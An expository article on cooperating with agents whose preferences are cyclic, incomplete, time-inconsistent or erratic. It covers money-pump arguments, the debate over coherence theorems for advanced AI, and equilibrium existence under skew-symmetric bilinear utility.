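# Cooperation with agents whose preferences are intransitive or inconsistent

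## Preferences, consistency and reliability

In decision theory and game theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, an animal, a firm, a state or a computer program. In most models of cooperation, agents have consistent preferences. Each agent can rank all the outcomes, keeps the same ranking from the time of an agreement until it is carried out, and always acts on that ranking. Economists' standard results on bargains and promises depend heavily on this assumption, but real agents often violate it. A person's preferences can be circular, or change as a temptation gets closer. A committee can vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A, even when each member's preferences are consistent. A language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

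Researchers in game theory, matching theory, the philosophy of promising, the political science of alliances and, more recently, AI testing have studied more or less separately how well anyone can cooperate with an agent whose preferences are intransitive or inconsistent. They share a few definitions.

### Preference relations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) takes weak preference as the basic relation. An agent weakly prefers A to B (A ≽ B) if it considers A at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and it is indifferent between them if both hold. In ordinary usage, "prefers" means the strict relation.

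A preference relation is complete if, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda has an incomplete preference. This differs from indifference, and a small bonus usually shows which of the two a person has. A person who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a dollar. Sparing one stone of the pyramids makes their destruction slightly less bad, but a person who could not rank it against the panda's extinction still cannot.

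Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to a sandwich, but has no preference between soup and a sandwich, has intransitive preferences. These preferences are still acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start. If the diner instead prefers the sandwich to the soup, the three preferences form a cycle. Every cycle violates transitivity, but many intransitive preferences are acyclic. An agent with acyclic preferences can always find at least one option on any finite menu to which it prefers nothing else. The diner with the cycle can't do this on a menu of these three dishes, because for each dish there is another the diner prefers.

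Indifference can also be intransitive. The encyclopedia's example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each later cup has one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste a difference of one grain, so the drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

People use "inconsistent" for at least four conditions: cycles, incompleteness, dynamic inconsistency and erratic choice. An agent can have any one of them without the others.

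Incompleteness differs from the other inconsistencies in that authors disagree over whether it is a fault. Bayesian decision theorists start from an agent with a complete ordering, so anyone who equates rationality with the theory's axioms will count a gap in the ordering as a failure of rationality. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often neither have nor need complete preferences. For example, someone who knows that A is the best of five objects has no reason to rank the other four. It also separates gaps that reflection would close in exactly one way, those it could close in several ways, and those that nothing will close because the agent cannot put the advantages on one scale. Only the first kind looks much like ignorance or haste. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, think it unrealistic to rule out a lack of preference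 between gambles that involve complicated trade-offs. Incompleteness seems not to be a fault, at least where the agent's preferences settle every choice it faces.

Many economists treat transitivity as a precondition of rationality, partly because a trader could profit by leading an agent with cyclic preferences through a series of trades back to where it started (a money pump). The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and compared "preferred to" with "longer than". If length were not transitive, he argued, it would be unclear what measuring it with numbers meant. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit 2024) contrasts this with a reply by Paul Anand, who used sports teams as his comparison. The top team in a league may lose regularly to a lower team whose composition happens to suit the match, and nobody finds that incoherent. Veit argues that there is no single true theory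 of rationality to settle the matter, and that transitivity belongs in some models and not in others, depending on their purpose. Whether the agent is irrational matters less for cooperation than it might seem, because a prospective partner wants to know what the agent will do and can't learn that from the label "irrational".

Dynamic inconsistency is preferring a plan now but later preferring to abandon it, without having learned anything new. For example, on Monday a man prefers to spend Saturday morning helping a friend move house, but on Saturday he would rather stay in bed, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. If he cancelled because he had broken his leg, he would not be inconsistent, because the injury is new information. His preferences at each moment may be complete and transitive, so testing them on any single day would not reveal the inconsistency. A common cause of dynamic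 inconsistency is present bias, the extra weight that people give to payoffs they receive now.

Erratic choice means choosing differently when the same options come up again, and it is easy to mistake for a cycle. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, Jim, a doctoral student, meets his adviser on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and each time lets her choose between two places. She always picks the one nearer to where she teaches that day, so her ranking on any given day is transitive. But she teaches in a different building each day, and over 30 choices of each pair, her choices look like a cycle: she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times.

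Bob's adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. No mixture of transitive rankings can produce this record, although it looks tidier than that of Jim's adviser. If Bob's adviser had a transitive ranking on every occasion, he would rank the library above the alumni centre on at most 10% of occasions and the coffee shop above the library on at most another 10%. He would therefore rank the alumni centre above the coffee shop on at least 80% of occasions, but he chooses it on only 70%. In general, if P(x,y) is the probability of choosing x over y, any mixture of transitive rankings satisfies P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1. The left-hand side is exactly 1 for Jim's adviser and 1.1 for Bob's.

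### Reliability and the prisoner's dilemma

Reliability is the probability that an agent does its part of an agreement in the circumstances the parties meant the agreement to cover. It is easy to overestimate reliability by ignoring which circumstances those are. Suppose a merchant promises grain at a fixed price, delivers in nine ordinary years, and defaults in the tenth, when the market price doubles. If the buyer wanted the contract as protection against such years, the merchant's record of nine deliveries in ten years greatly overstates its reliability.

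How far anyone can rely on an agent depends on whether there is an agreement that nobody wants to leave, whether the agent will carry it out when the time comes, and whether an outsider can draw the agent away. The answers to these three questions can differ for the same agent, as a small game shows.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the payoff table below lists the agent's own payoff first.

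| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The agent gains one point by defecting whatever the partner does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated. Both have consistent preferences, since each ranks the payoffs 2, 1, 0, −1, completely and transitively, and the ranking doesn't change over time. But in a single round, an agent that cares only about these payoffs will defect however consistent it is, so consistency does not guarantee reliability. That leaves the question of whether reliability requires consistency.

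If the same two players meet repeatedly, with no known last round, defecting now can reduce the defector's later payoffs. How much that loss matters to the defector now depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a payoff for each round of waiting. With δ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now.

A player using grim trigger cooperates until their partner defects once, then defects in every later round. Tit-for-tat is milder, because the player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

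Against a partner who plays grim trigger, cooperating forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Defecting immediately yields 2 and then 0 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2. With these payoffs, the threshold against tit-for-tat is the same.

At δ = 0.9, two players of grim trigger both want to keep their agreement, since staying is worth 10 points and leaving is worth 2. Each will keep it as long as they weigh the future in later rounds as they did when they agreed, and don't defect by accident. An outsider would have to offer one of them more than 8 points to defect.

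Each step of that calculation depends on some form of consistency. A player who gives the current round special weight has no single δ to put in the formula. An erratic player will eventually defect without having judged it worthwhile, and grim trigger punishes this as it would a deliberate defection. A preference cycle causes a problem even earlier in the calculation, because no payoffs can represent it. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the payoffs would have to satisfy a > b > c > a, which is impossible. It then has no clear meaning to say that luring the agent away takes 8 points, and an outsider might do it with a series of offers that each look like a small improvement.

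### Where cycles come from

An agent can have cyclic preferences without making a mistake. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, names two conditions that produce cycles, which are judging by several criteria and being unable to tell close cases apart. Both apply to an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. She takes the higher-scoring applicant only if the gap is more than 3 IQ points, and otherwise takes the more experienced one. If three applicants have scores of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience respectively, she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third on experience, but the third to the first on intelligence.

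The rule comes from Tversky (1969), *Intransitivity of Preferences*, who designed an experiment to detect people using it. He made five gambles, running in even steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. As the prize fell, the average winnings per play rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so between neighbouring gambles the difference in odds was hard to see and the 25-cent difference in prize was obvious. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned towards the pattern he expected. Each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, and played one choice per session for real money.

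Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices. One student took the bigger prize in 75 to 85% of the choices between adjacent gambles in the row, but took the smaller prize with the better odds 85% of the time when choosing between the gambles at the two ends. In interviews afterwards, most of the students insisted that people's preferences are, and should be, transitive.

By Tversky's statistics, the violations were significant for five of the eight students. A 1985 reanalysis found an error in his test and cut the count to one, and Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, put it at three using more accurate methods. Regenwetter and colleagues dispute the criterion as well as the calculation, since Jim's adviser would fail a test based on majority choices. Under their own inequality, only one of Tversky's students shows a significant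 violation. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles, and found significant violations in one person. But in data on 12 birds from a 2001 study by Waite, they found significant violations in four.

Birnbaum's *Dominance and transitivity* also allowed for response errors and estimated a violation rate of about 3% among 220 participants. The strongest evidence for genuine intransitivity comes from response times. People decide slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when noise can most easily flip a choice, so a cycle made up entirely of quick choices is hard to attribute to noise. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) applied this reasoning to two earlier experiments and found that all the choices were quick in 54% of the apparent violations in one and 90% of those in the other. A stricter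 version of the test, which does not depend on any particular model of the noise, still left a substantial number of real cycles. In the most common ones, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them all in one large trade-off.

Genuine cycles probably exist, in a minority of people and mostly with options that lend themselves to cycles, and much of what looks like a cycle is erratic choice. This is less reassuring when someone else can arrange the options an agent meets. Tversky doubted that his students were irrational. He thought their shortcuts would serve well enough as long as nobody arranged the options to exploit them, as he had done in the laboratory. He also described a customer who sets out to buy the plainest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman suggests power steering, then a good radio, then power brakes, and each seems worth its modest price. The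 customer arrives at $2,593 and finds that he would rather have the plain car than pay $504 for the extras.

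## How cyclic preferences can be exploited

Suppose Bo has promised Ann outcome B, but he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An outsider offers him A in exchange for B and one unit of money, and he accepts. The outsider then trades him C for A, and then B for C, charging one unit each time. Bo ends up with B again, but three units poorer. He also wasn't keeping his agreement with Ann between the first trade and the third, so if she needed B during that time, she went without it.

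This money pump works as long as the fees are too small to reverse any of Bo's preferences. If A − 1 stands for having A and one unit less money, the condition is

B − 3 ≻ C − 2 ≻ A − 1 ≻ B,

although Bo would of course rather have B than B − 3. Fees this small should usually exist, because someone who strictly prefers one thing to another will normally pay at least a little to get it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic choosing between job offers in 1955. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, because it pays so much more. But an associate professorship at $5,500 looks better than the assistant post, since it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and the full professorship looks better than the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, and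 the academic ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

### What foresight changes

One could object that Bo should foresee where the trades are leading. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* examines this objection using an agent who knows every offer in advance and reasons by backward induction. The agent works out what he would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide what to do at the one before it, and so on back to the first.

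Suppose the offers stop as soon as Bo refuses one. The table below gives the decision tree, starting from the last offer. "Ends with" means the final result, once Bo has taken his later choices into account.

| Offer | Bo holds | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he ends with | Bo's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (B for C) | C − 2 | B − 3 | C − 2 | Accept |
| Second (C for A) | A − 1 | B − 3 | A − 1 | Refuse |
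| First (A for B) | B | A − 1 | B | Accept |

If Bo held C, he would buy B, so accepting C means ending with B − 3. He would rather keep A − 1, so he would refuse C. Since he knows he will stop at A, he buys it. Rabinowicz gets the same result, as does Gustafsson in a tree where only the last trade costs money.

Foresight saves Bo two units but makes things worse for Ann, because Bo now leaves B for A and stays there instead of coming back.

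Foresight no longer protects Bo's money if the outsider is persistent. Suppose the outsider makes three rounds of offers whatever Bo does, and repeats any offer that Bo refuses.

| Round | Bo holds | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he ends with | Bo's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C − 2 | B − 3 | C − 2 | Accept |
| 3 | A − 1 | C − 2 | A − 1 | Accept |
| 3 | B | A − 1 | B | Accept |
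| 2 | A − 1 | B − 3 | C − 2 | Accept |
| 2 | B | C − 2 | A − 1 | Accept |
| 1 | B | B − 3 | C − 2 | Accept |

In this tree, refusing an offer doesn't end the trading. It only leaves Bo with one trade fewer by the end, and he always prefers the result of one more trade. So he accepts all three offers and ends with B − 3, even though he could foresee this from the start. Gustafsson's version of the tree leads to the same three acceptances.

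Rabinowicz proved that if the fees are small enough, the agent will trade in every round, however many there are. The number of rounds therefore determines what Bo ends up with. After two rounds he has C − 2, which he likes less than the B he started with, even though he hasn't completed the cycle. After four rounds he has A − 4. An outsider who wants to break up the agreement with Ann as well as collect fees only has to choose a number of rounds that isn't a multiple of three.

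Some philosophers object to this use of backward induction. To decide whether to accept the first offer, Bo has to predict what he would do after refusing it. But refusing would have been irrational, and it isn't clear why he should trust himself to choose rationally after that. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answered this objection in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) by looking at decision problems in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealing.

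Gustafsson's book includes a pump of this kind. In terms of Bo's preferences, the outsider first offers to let him keep B for a payment of one unit. If he refuses, the outsider offers him C for nothing, and if he refuses that, A for nothing. The offers end once he accepts one. At the last offer, Bo would take A rather than keep B. He prefers C to A, so he would accept C at the second offer. He prefers B − 1 to C, so he pays at the first. He could keep B for free by refusing all three offers, but he can't rely on himself to do that. Ann does well here, since Bo in effect pays the outsider not to tempt him. But Bo's payments can be large. Gustafsson extends the series of offers until the agent pays more than a million dollars.

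Bo would avoid all these pumps if he could pick an outcome at the start and stick to it whatever he later preferred. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some writers on AI safety draw a much broader conclusion from money pumps, that sufficiently advanced AI systems would behave as expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent assigns a value to every outcome and always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. According to these writers, "coherence theorems" show that any agent whose behaviour doesn't fit this description is liable to choose dominated strategies, which sufficiently advanced AI systems would avoid. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

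In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none establishes the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. Their theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and neither do the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but these arguments restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

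*Money pumping*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, proves that an agent is immune to one type of money pump if and only if its preferences satisfy independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. (Independence requires that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change that preference.) But the proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, so it doesn't apply to agents with cyclic preferences.

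Thornley accepts that money-pump arguments exist but points out that they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. He focuses on incomplete preferences. Suppose someone owns a Fabergé egg and can't rank it against a long-lost wedding album, even if the price of the egg changes by a dollar. A trader offers the album for the egg, then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. Neither trade goes against the owner's preferences, but an owner who makes both ends up with the same egg and one dollar less.

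But the owner doesn't have to make both trades. Under Thornley's policy, an agent never chooses an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. An owner who has traded the egg for the album would then refuse to pay a dollar to get the egg back. Refusing goes against no preference, because the owner doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every pump aimed at incomplete preferences. He also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against a preference if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can reason by backward induction.

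Gustafsson would object to the policy because he assumes that only the options an agent can still reach should affect what is rational for it to choose. On that assumption, it is irrelevant that the owner once had the egg. This objection matters if the question is what rationality requires, but Thornley is asking what advanced agents will do. An agent that can follow the policy without giving up anything it prefers has a good reason to follow it, whether or not rationality requires it to.

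The requirement to know the offers in advance is a more serious limit in practice. An agent that doesn't know what is coming may give up something good and then find that everything left is worse. Thornley replies that this loss reflects the agent's ignorance, not necessarily a fault in its preferences. That is a fair defence of the preferences, but it doesn't help a partner who was counting on the agent's money.

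The policy also doesn't solve Bo's problem, because his strict preferences aren't transitive. Suppose he has given up B for A, refused C once, and now faces the last offer of C. The policy rules out C, because he turned down B and prefers B to C. So he must keep A, although he prefers C to A. If refusing C in the previous round also counts as turning it down, the policy rules out A as well, leaving him no permitted choice. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid a sure loss without going against any of them, but an agent with cyclic preferences has to go against one of them to do so.

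### What limits exploitation in practice

To run the full money pump, a seller must be able to supply all three outcomes and take them back. The dean could do this while he still had all three contracts on his desk. But merged companies usually can't separate for a small fee, so many real agreements allow an outsider only one or two trades.

The seller doesn't need to know more than the victim does, and in a later paper Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in these arguments as a clever bookie with no extra knowledge. The seller may not even need to know about the cycle. If a trader has a standing offer to swap any of the three outcomes for any other at one unit per swap, a short-sighted Bo will keep trading around the cycle without prompting. Finding a customer like Bo is harder, because genuine cycles seem to be uncommon in people, and someone who merely chooses erratically will turn down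 some of the trades.

The victim may find the cycle hard to see, because each offer involves only two options. Tversky's car buyer noticed what the extras had cost only when he compared the finished car with the plain one. People can overlook a total cost even when nobody is hiding it. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) cites a finding that only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the ink price per page when they bought the printer.

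Competition between sellers can also protect the victim. Laibson's example is someone who believes eating an apple will save their life, and so values an apple at $10,000,000. The mistake costs nothing in a competitive market, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But it is expensive if they believe only one farm's apples will work and the farmer knows this.

Laibson shows the same effect with a present-biased consumer who has 3 units to consume on day one, 2 on day two and 1 on day three. The consumer values c units on a given day at ln c and gives each future day half the weight of the current one. On day one, the consumer wrongly expects to weigh days two and three equally when day two comes.

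On day one, a monopolist offers to replace the consumer's (3, 2, 1) with about (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). The consumer accepts, finding this just as good because it evens out the two later days. On day two, the consumer gives that day extra weight and accepts 1.84 and 0.92 for the two remaining days in place of 1.46 on each. The consumer ends up with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is less on every day than at the start, and the monopolist has gained about a third of a unit out of six.

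If traders compete, they offer the consumer better terms. The consumer first swaps (3, 2, 1) for (3, 1.5, 1.5), then swaps back on day two and loses nothing. Laibson calculates that a consumer who correctly predicts their own bias would keep (3, 2, 1) even when dealing with a monopolist.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general version of this result. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The theorem requires preferences to be time-separable, meaning that the value of consuming something on one day doesn't depend on what the consumer has on other days. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, add that consumers must know current and future prices, and that these must stay fixed. They also describe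 a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv, in which the value of later consumption depends on earlier consumption and a consumer loses wealth in a competitive market. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) finds that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only if people misjudge what they will do later.

Avoiding a money pump doesn't guarantee a good result. If Laibson's consumer starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5), competitive trading leads to (3, 2, 1). This is worse than not trading at all, judged by the consumer's preferences on any of the three days. It happens even if the consumer foresees it, unless the consumer can make a binding commitment on day one.

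The theorem doesn't cover Bo, because it applies to people whose preferences change from day to day but who have a utility function on each day, and no utility function can represent a cycle. By similar reasoning, though, competition would help protect his money. If several sellers could supply A, B and C, they would undercut each other until the fee barely covered the cost of a trade, so Bo would lose very little each time he went round the cycle. But he would still have no reason to stop. Competition wouldn't keep him in his agreement with Ann, and she would have more sellers to worry about.

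Rival sellers also have little reason to tell Bo about his cycle. Laibson makes this point with a model of a bank that offers a cheap account and makes its money on hidden charges. A rival with no hidden charges could warn the bank's customers, but once they understood the charges, they would do better to keep the cheap account and avoid them. The rival would therefore pay for the warning without gaining any customers.

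### Whether the agent learns to refuse

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that these arguments ignore an agent's memory. The objection is reasonable, since anyone who has lost three units this way will probably be more careful next time. But remembering the loss won't help Bo if he still acts on each preference. He has to refuse a trade that he wants. If his rule is never to buy back something he has sold, he stops at C, having paid two units for an outcome he likes less than B. If he refuses C, he stops at A. Ann gets what he promised only if he refuses the first trade.

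Bo could also change the preferences themselves. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what it would take for the risk of exploitation to make an agent more consistent. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which can be difficult if it only appears across many preferences. The likely loss has to be large enough to be worth dealing with. The agent has to treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing the money was fine because each trade was an improvement. The agent also has to be able to alter its own preferences, unless someone with power over it, such as the developer of an AI system, does so instead. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards consistency, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

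This seems about right for Bo. He would have a strong reason to change if an outsider took three units from him every day, but not if he lost only three units in his lifetime. The argument also gives no reason to expect a capable agent to be consistent about choices that nobody has yet tried to exploit.

Even if Bo becomes consistent, Ann may not benefit. He can break the cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences. If he comes to prefer B to A, then B is his favourite and Ann is safe. If he comes to prefer A to C, he ranks A first and B second. If he comes to prefer C to B, then B is his last choice. He can't be pumped after any of these changes, but in the last two cases he consistently prefers something else to B.

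### What a partner should fear

How much Bo's losses matter to Ann depends on whether she needs his money. She may not care that he is three units poorer if he only has to hand over B, but she should care a great deal if he has agreed to pay half the costs of a joint project.

Sharing assets can also create a money pump. Rabinowicz describes a married couple who own everything jointly but trade separately. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. If they start with x, an outsider can sell y to the wife for x, z to the husband for y, and x to the wife for z, charging a fee each time. Neither of them has cyclic preferences, but together they end up with x again and less money. If Ann and Bo pool their resources, they should therefore require both signatures for a trade, even if each of them is consistent.

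Bo's departure is usually the greater risk to Ann, because it takes only one trade. A consistent Bo who preferred A to B would also leave an agreement on B for A if nothing bound him to it, but Ann could have avoided this by agreeing on A in the first place, if she could accept it. If Bo's preferences are cyclic, changing the agreement doesn't help, because an outsider can sell him C if he promises A, or B if he promises C.

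A deposit would help if Ann can collect it. Suppose Bo forfeits a sum to Ann as soon as he gives up B, and the sum is more than he would pay to swap B for A. Bo will then refuse the first offer if he is short-sighted, and also if he looks ahead through three rounds of offers. Looking ahead, he reasons backwards from the last round. If he still held B in that round, he would keep it because giving it up costs too much. If he bought A in the second round, he would go on to trade it for C, which he likes less than B. If he bought A in the first round, he would trade all the way round to B and have less money. The deposit protects less well against an outsider who can pay it on Bo's behalf and recover the money from his later trades.

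## Whether a stable agreement exists

Without a deposit, Bo will leave an agreement on A, B or C as soon as someone offers him the outcome he prefers to it. But he and Ann could agree to draw lots among the three. For a large class of agents with cyclic preferences, the odds can be set so that the agent prefers nothing else to the draw.

### Nash equilibrium without transitivity

Game theorists usually test whether an agreement is stable by asking if it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would rather switch while the others keep theirs. Some games have no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomise. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always rather have shown the other side. If both players toss their coins, neither can do better than an even chance of winning.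 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players can randomise. But he assumed that players maximise expected utility, which requires transitive preferences.

In 1982, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced a weaker theory, skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. Instead of giving each lottery a score, it uses a function f to compare two lotteries directly. The agent prefers lottery p to lottery q if f(p,q) is positive, prefers q if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. The function has to satisfy two conditions:

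f(p,q) = −f(q,p)

f(λp + (1−λ)r, q) = λf(p,q) + (1−λ)f(r,q), for any λ between 0 and 1.

Together they make f linear in each lottery, so its values for pairs of certain outcomes determine all its other values. Expected utility is the special case f(p,q) = u(p) − u(q), as *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) points out. In that case, f(A,C) must equal f(A,B) + f(B,C), which rules out cycles. SSB utility does not require this equality in general. According to *SSB utility theory* (1984), it drops von Neumann and Morgenstern's transitivity and independence axioms but keeps much of the rest of their structure.

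We can interpret f as a measure of regret. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) notes that SSB utility coincides with regret theory when the lotteries are independent. In regret theory, people judge what they get partly by comparing it with what they would have got from the other choice.

Suppose that for Bo, f(A,B) = 1, f(B,C) = 2 and f(C,A) = 3, so the strongest preference in his cycle is for C over A. If a lottery p gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, then:

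f(p,A) = 3c − b

f(p,B) = a − 2c

f(p,C) = 2b − 3a

Bo prefers nothing else to p if none of these three values is negative. This requires b ≤ 3c, a ≥ 2c and b ≥ 1.5a. The last two conditions imply b ≥ 3c, so b = 3c and a = 2c. The probabilities add up to 1, so p = (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). This is Bo's maximal lottery, meaning he finds it at least as good as any outcome or any other lottery. Each outcome's probability is proportional to the strength of his preference between the other two.

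Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that every SSB agent has a maximal lottery on a finite set of outcomes. Two copies of Bo could play a game in which each names an outcome, and the copy that names the less preferred one pays the other the value of f. The game is symmetric, so neither copy can have an advantage, and each has a maximal lottery, which is a way of randomising that never loses on average.

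Fishburn and Rosenthal (1986), in *Noncooperative games and nontransitive preferences*, proved that every finite game between SSB players has a Nash equilibrium. Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer (2002), in *Choice-Nash Equilibria*, credit Germain Kreweras with an earlier proof. Both proofs closely follow Nash's, which needs only a few facts about a player's best replies to the other players' strategies:

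- There is always at least one, because of the minimax theorem.
- Any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. A best reply x satisfies f(x,y) ≥ 0 for every alternative y, and averaging preserves this inequality.
- They don't disappear in the limit. If the others' strategies converge and the player's best replies converge too, the limit of those replies is a best reply to the limit of the others' strategies, because f is continuous.

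Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. This argument does not require preferences to be transitive.

An example in *Noncooperative games and nontransitive preferences* illustrates two uses of randomising for SSB players. Randomising hides a player's move from an opponent, as in matching pennies. It also resolves a cycle in the player's own preferences, so Bo would need his lottery even if he were choosing alone.

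### After the draw

Bo wants to leave the agreement whatever the draw gives, because he prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. People with consistent preferences can also regret a draw. If two heirs toss a coin for a house, the loser would still prefer to have the house, even if both think the toss was fair. But the winner, unlike Bo, is happy to keep the agreement.

Before the draw, however, Bo places no value on the right to swap outcomes afterwards. If he had that right and used it, he would end up with A half the time, B a sixth of the time and C a third of the time. All three values of f(p,·) are zero for his maximal lottery, so he is indifferent between it and every other lottery, including this one. Ann could therefore get him to give up the right before the draw for a trivial payment. An outsider who reached him first could also lure him away by offering any of the three outcomes plus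 a small bonus.

This gap between choosing a whole plan and choosing one step at a time makes planning harder for SSB agents. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) covers a special case in which linear programming can find the best choice once the decision is laid out as a table. If the preferences are transitive, the agent can also use backward induction. In *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences* (1988), LaValle and Fishburn study one-stage and two-stage decisions by agents with intransitive preferences and argue that cycles deserve serious consideration even in theories of how people ought to choose.

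Ann may also want to change the result. Suppose A is worth 3 points to her, B is worth 4 and C is worth nothing, so Bo's lottery gives her 3 points on average. If the draw gives C, both would rather have B, so they will presumably agree to switch. But if Bo foresees this, he in effect faces a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B, and he would rather have A for certain. The lottery is therefore stable only if they can also commit not to renegotiate.

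If neither Ann nor Bo can leave without the other's consent, they don't need a lottery to reach a stable agreement. Suppose they agree on A. Bo would rather have C and Ann would rather have B, so neither outcome is better than A for both. No lottery is either, because Bo prefers a lottery to A only if 3c > b, and Ann prefers it only if b > 3c.

Agreements like this exist for any number of SSB parties. The sum of their f functions is also an SSB function, so it has a maximal lottery. If every party preferred some alternative to that lottery, the sum would favour the alternative too, which is impossible. So Bo can make a stable agreement if he needs Ann's permission to leave it. If he can leave without her permission, an agreement with him may be stable only until the lottery is drawn.

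### How far the existence results extend

Players don't need SSB preferences for an equilibrium to exist. Shafer and Sonnenschein (1975), in *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences*, proved a more general theorem, which also allows a player's feasible choices to depend on what the others choose. Player i chooses xᵢ from a set Xᵢ. When all the players' choices together are x, write Fᵢ(x) for the choices feasible for player i and Pᵢ(x) for those that i strictly prefers to xᵢ. An equilibrium exists if the following hold for every player:

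- Xᵢ is non-empty, compact and convex. Convexity means that any average of two choices is also a choice.
- Fᵢ(x) is non-empty, compact and convex, and varies continuously with x.
- The graph of Pᵢ, {(x,y) : y ∈ Pᵢ(x)}, is open. A strict preference therefore survives any small enough change in the options.
- xᵢ ∉ co Pᵢ(x), where "co" stands for all the averages of a set's members. A player's choice is never an average of choices that the player prefers to it.

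In equilibrium, each player makes a feasible choice (xᵢ* ∈ Fᵢ(x*)) and prefers no other feasible choice to it (Pᵢ(x*) ∩ Fᵢ(x*) = ∅). Neither condition requires the players' preferences to be transitive or complete.

Bo meets the last condition when he can choose lotteries. The lotteries he prefers to p are those with f(q,p) > 0, and any average of them also satisfies this inequality. But p doesn't, because f(p,p) = 0, so p is not one of these averages. He would violate the condition if he disliked uncertainty so much that he preferred each of A, B and C to any draw that gave all three a substantial chance, because such a draw is an average of the three outcomes. The theorem would then not guarantee an equilibrium. Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer cite Vincent Crawford's example of a game that has no equilibrium because a similar condition fails.

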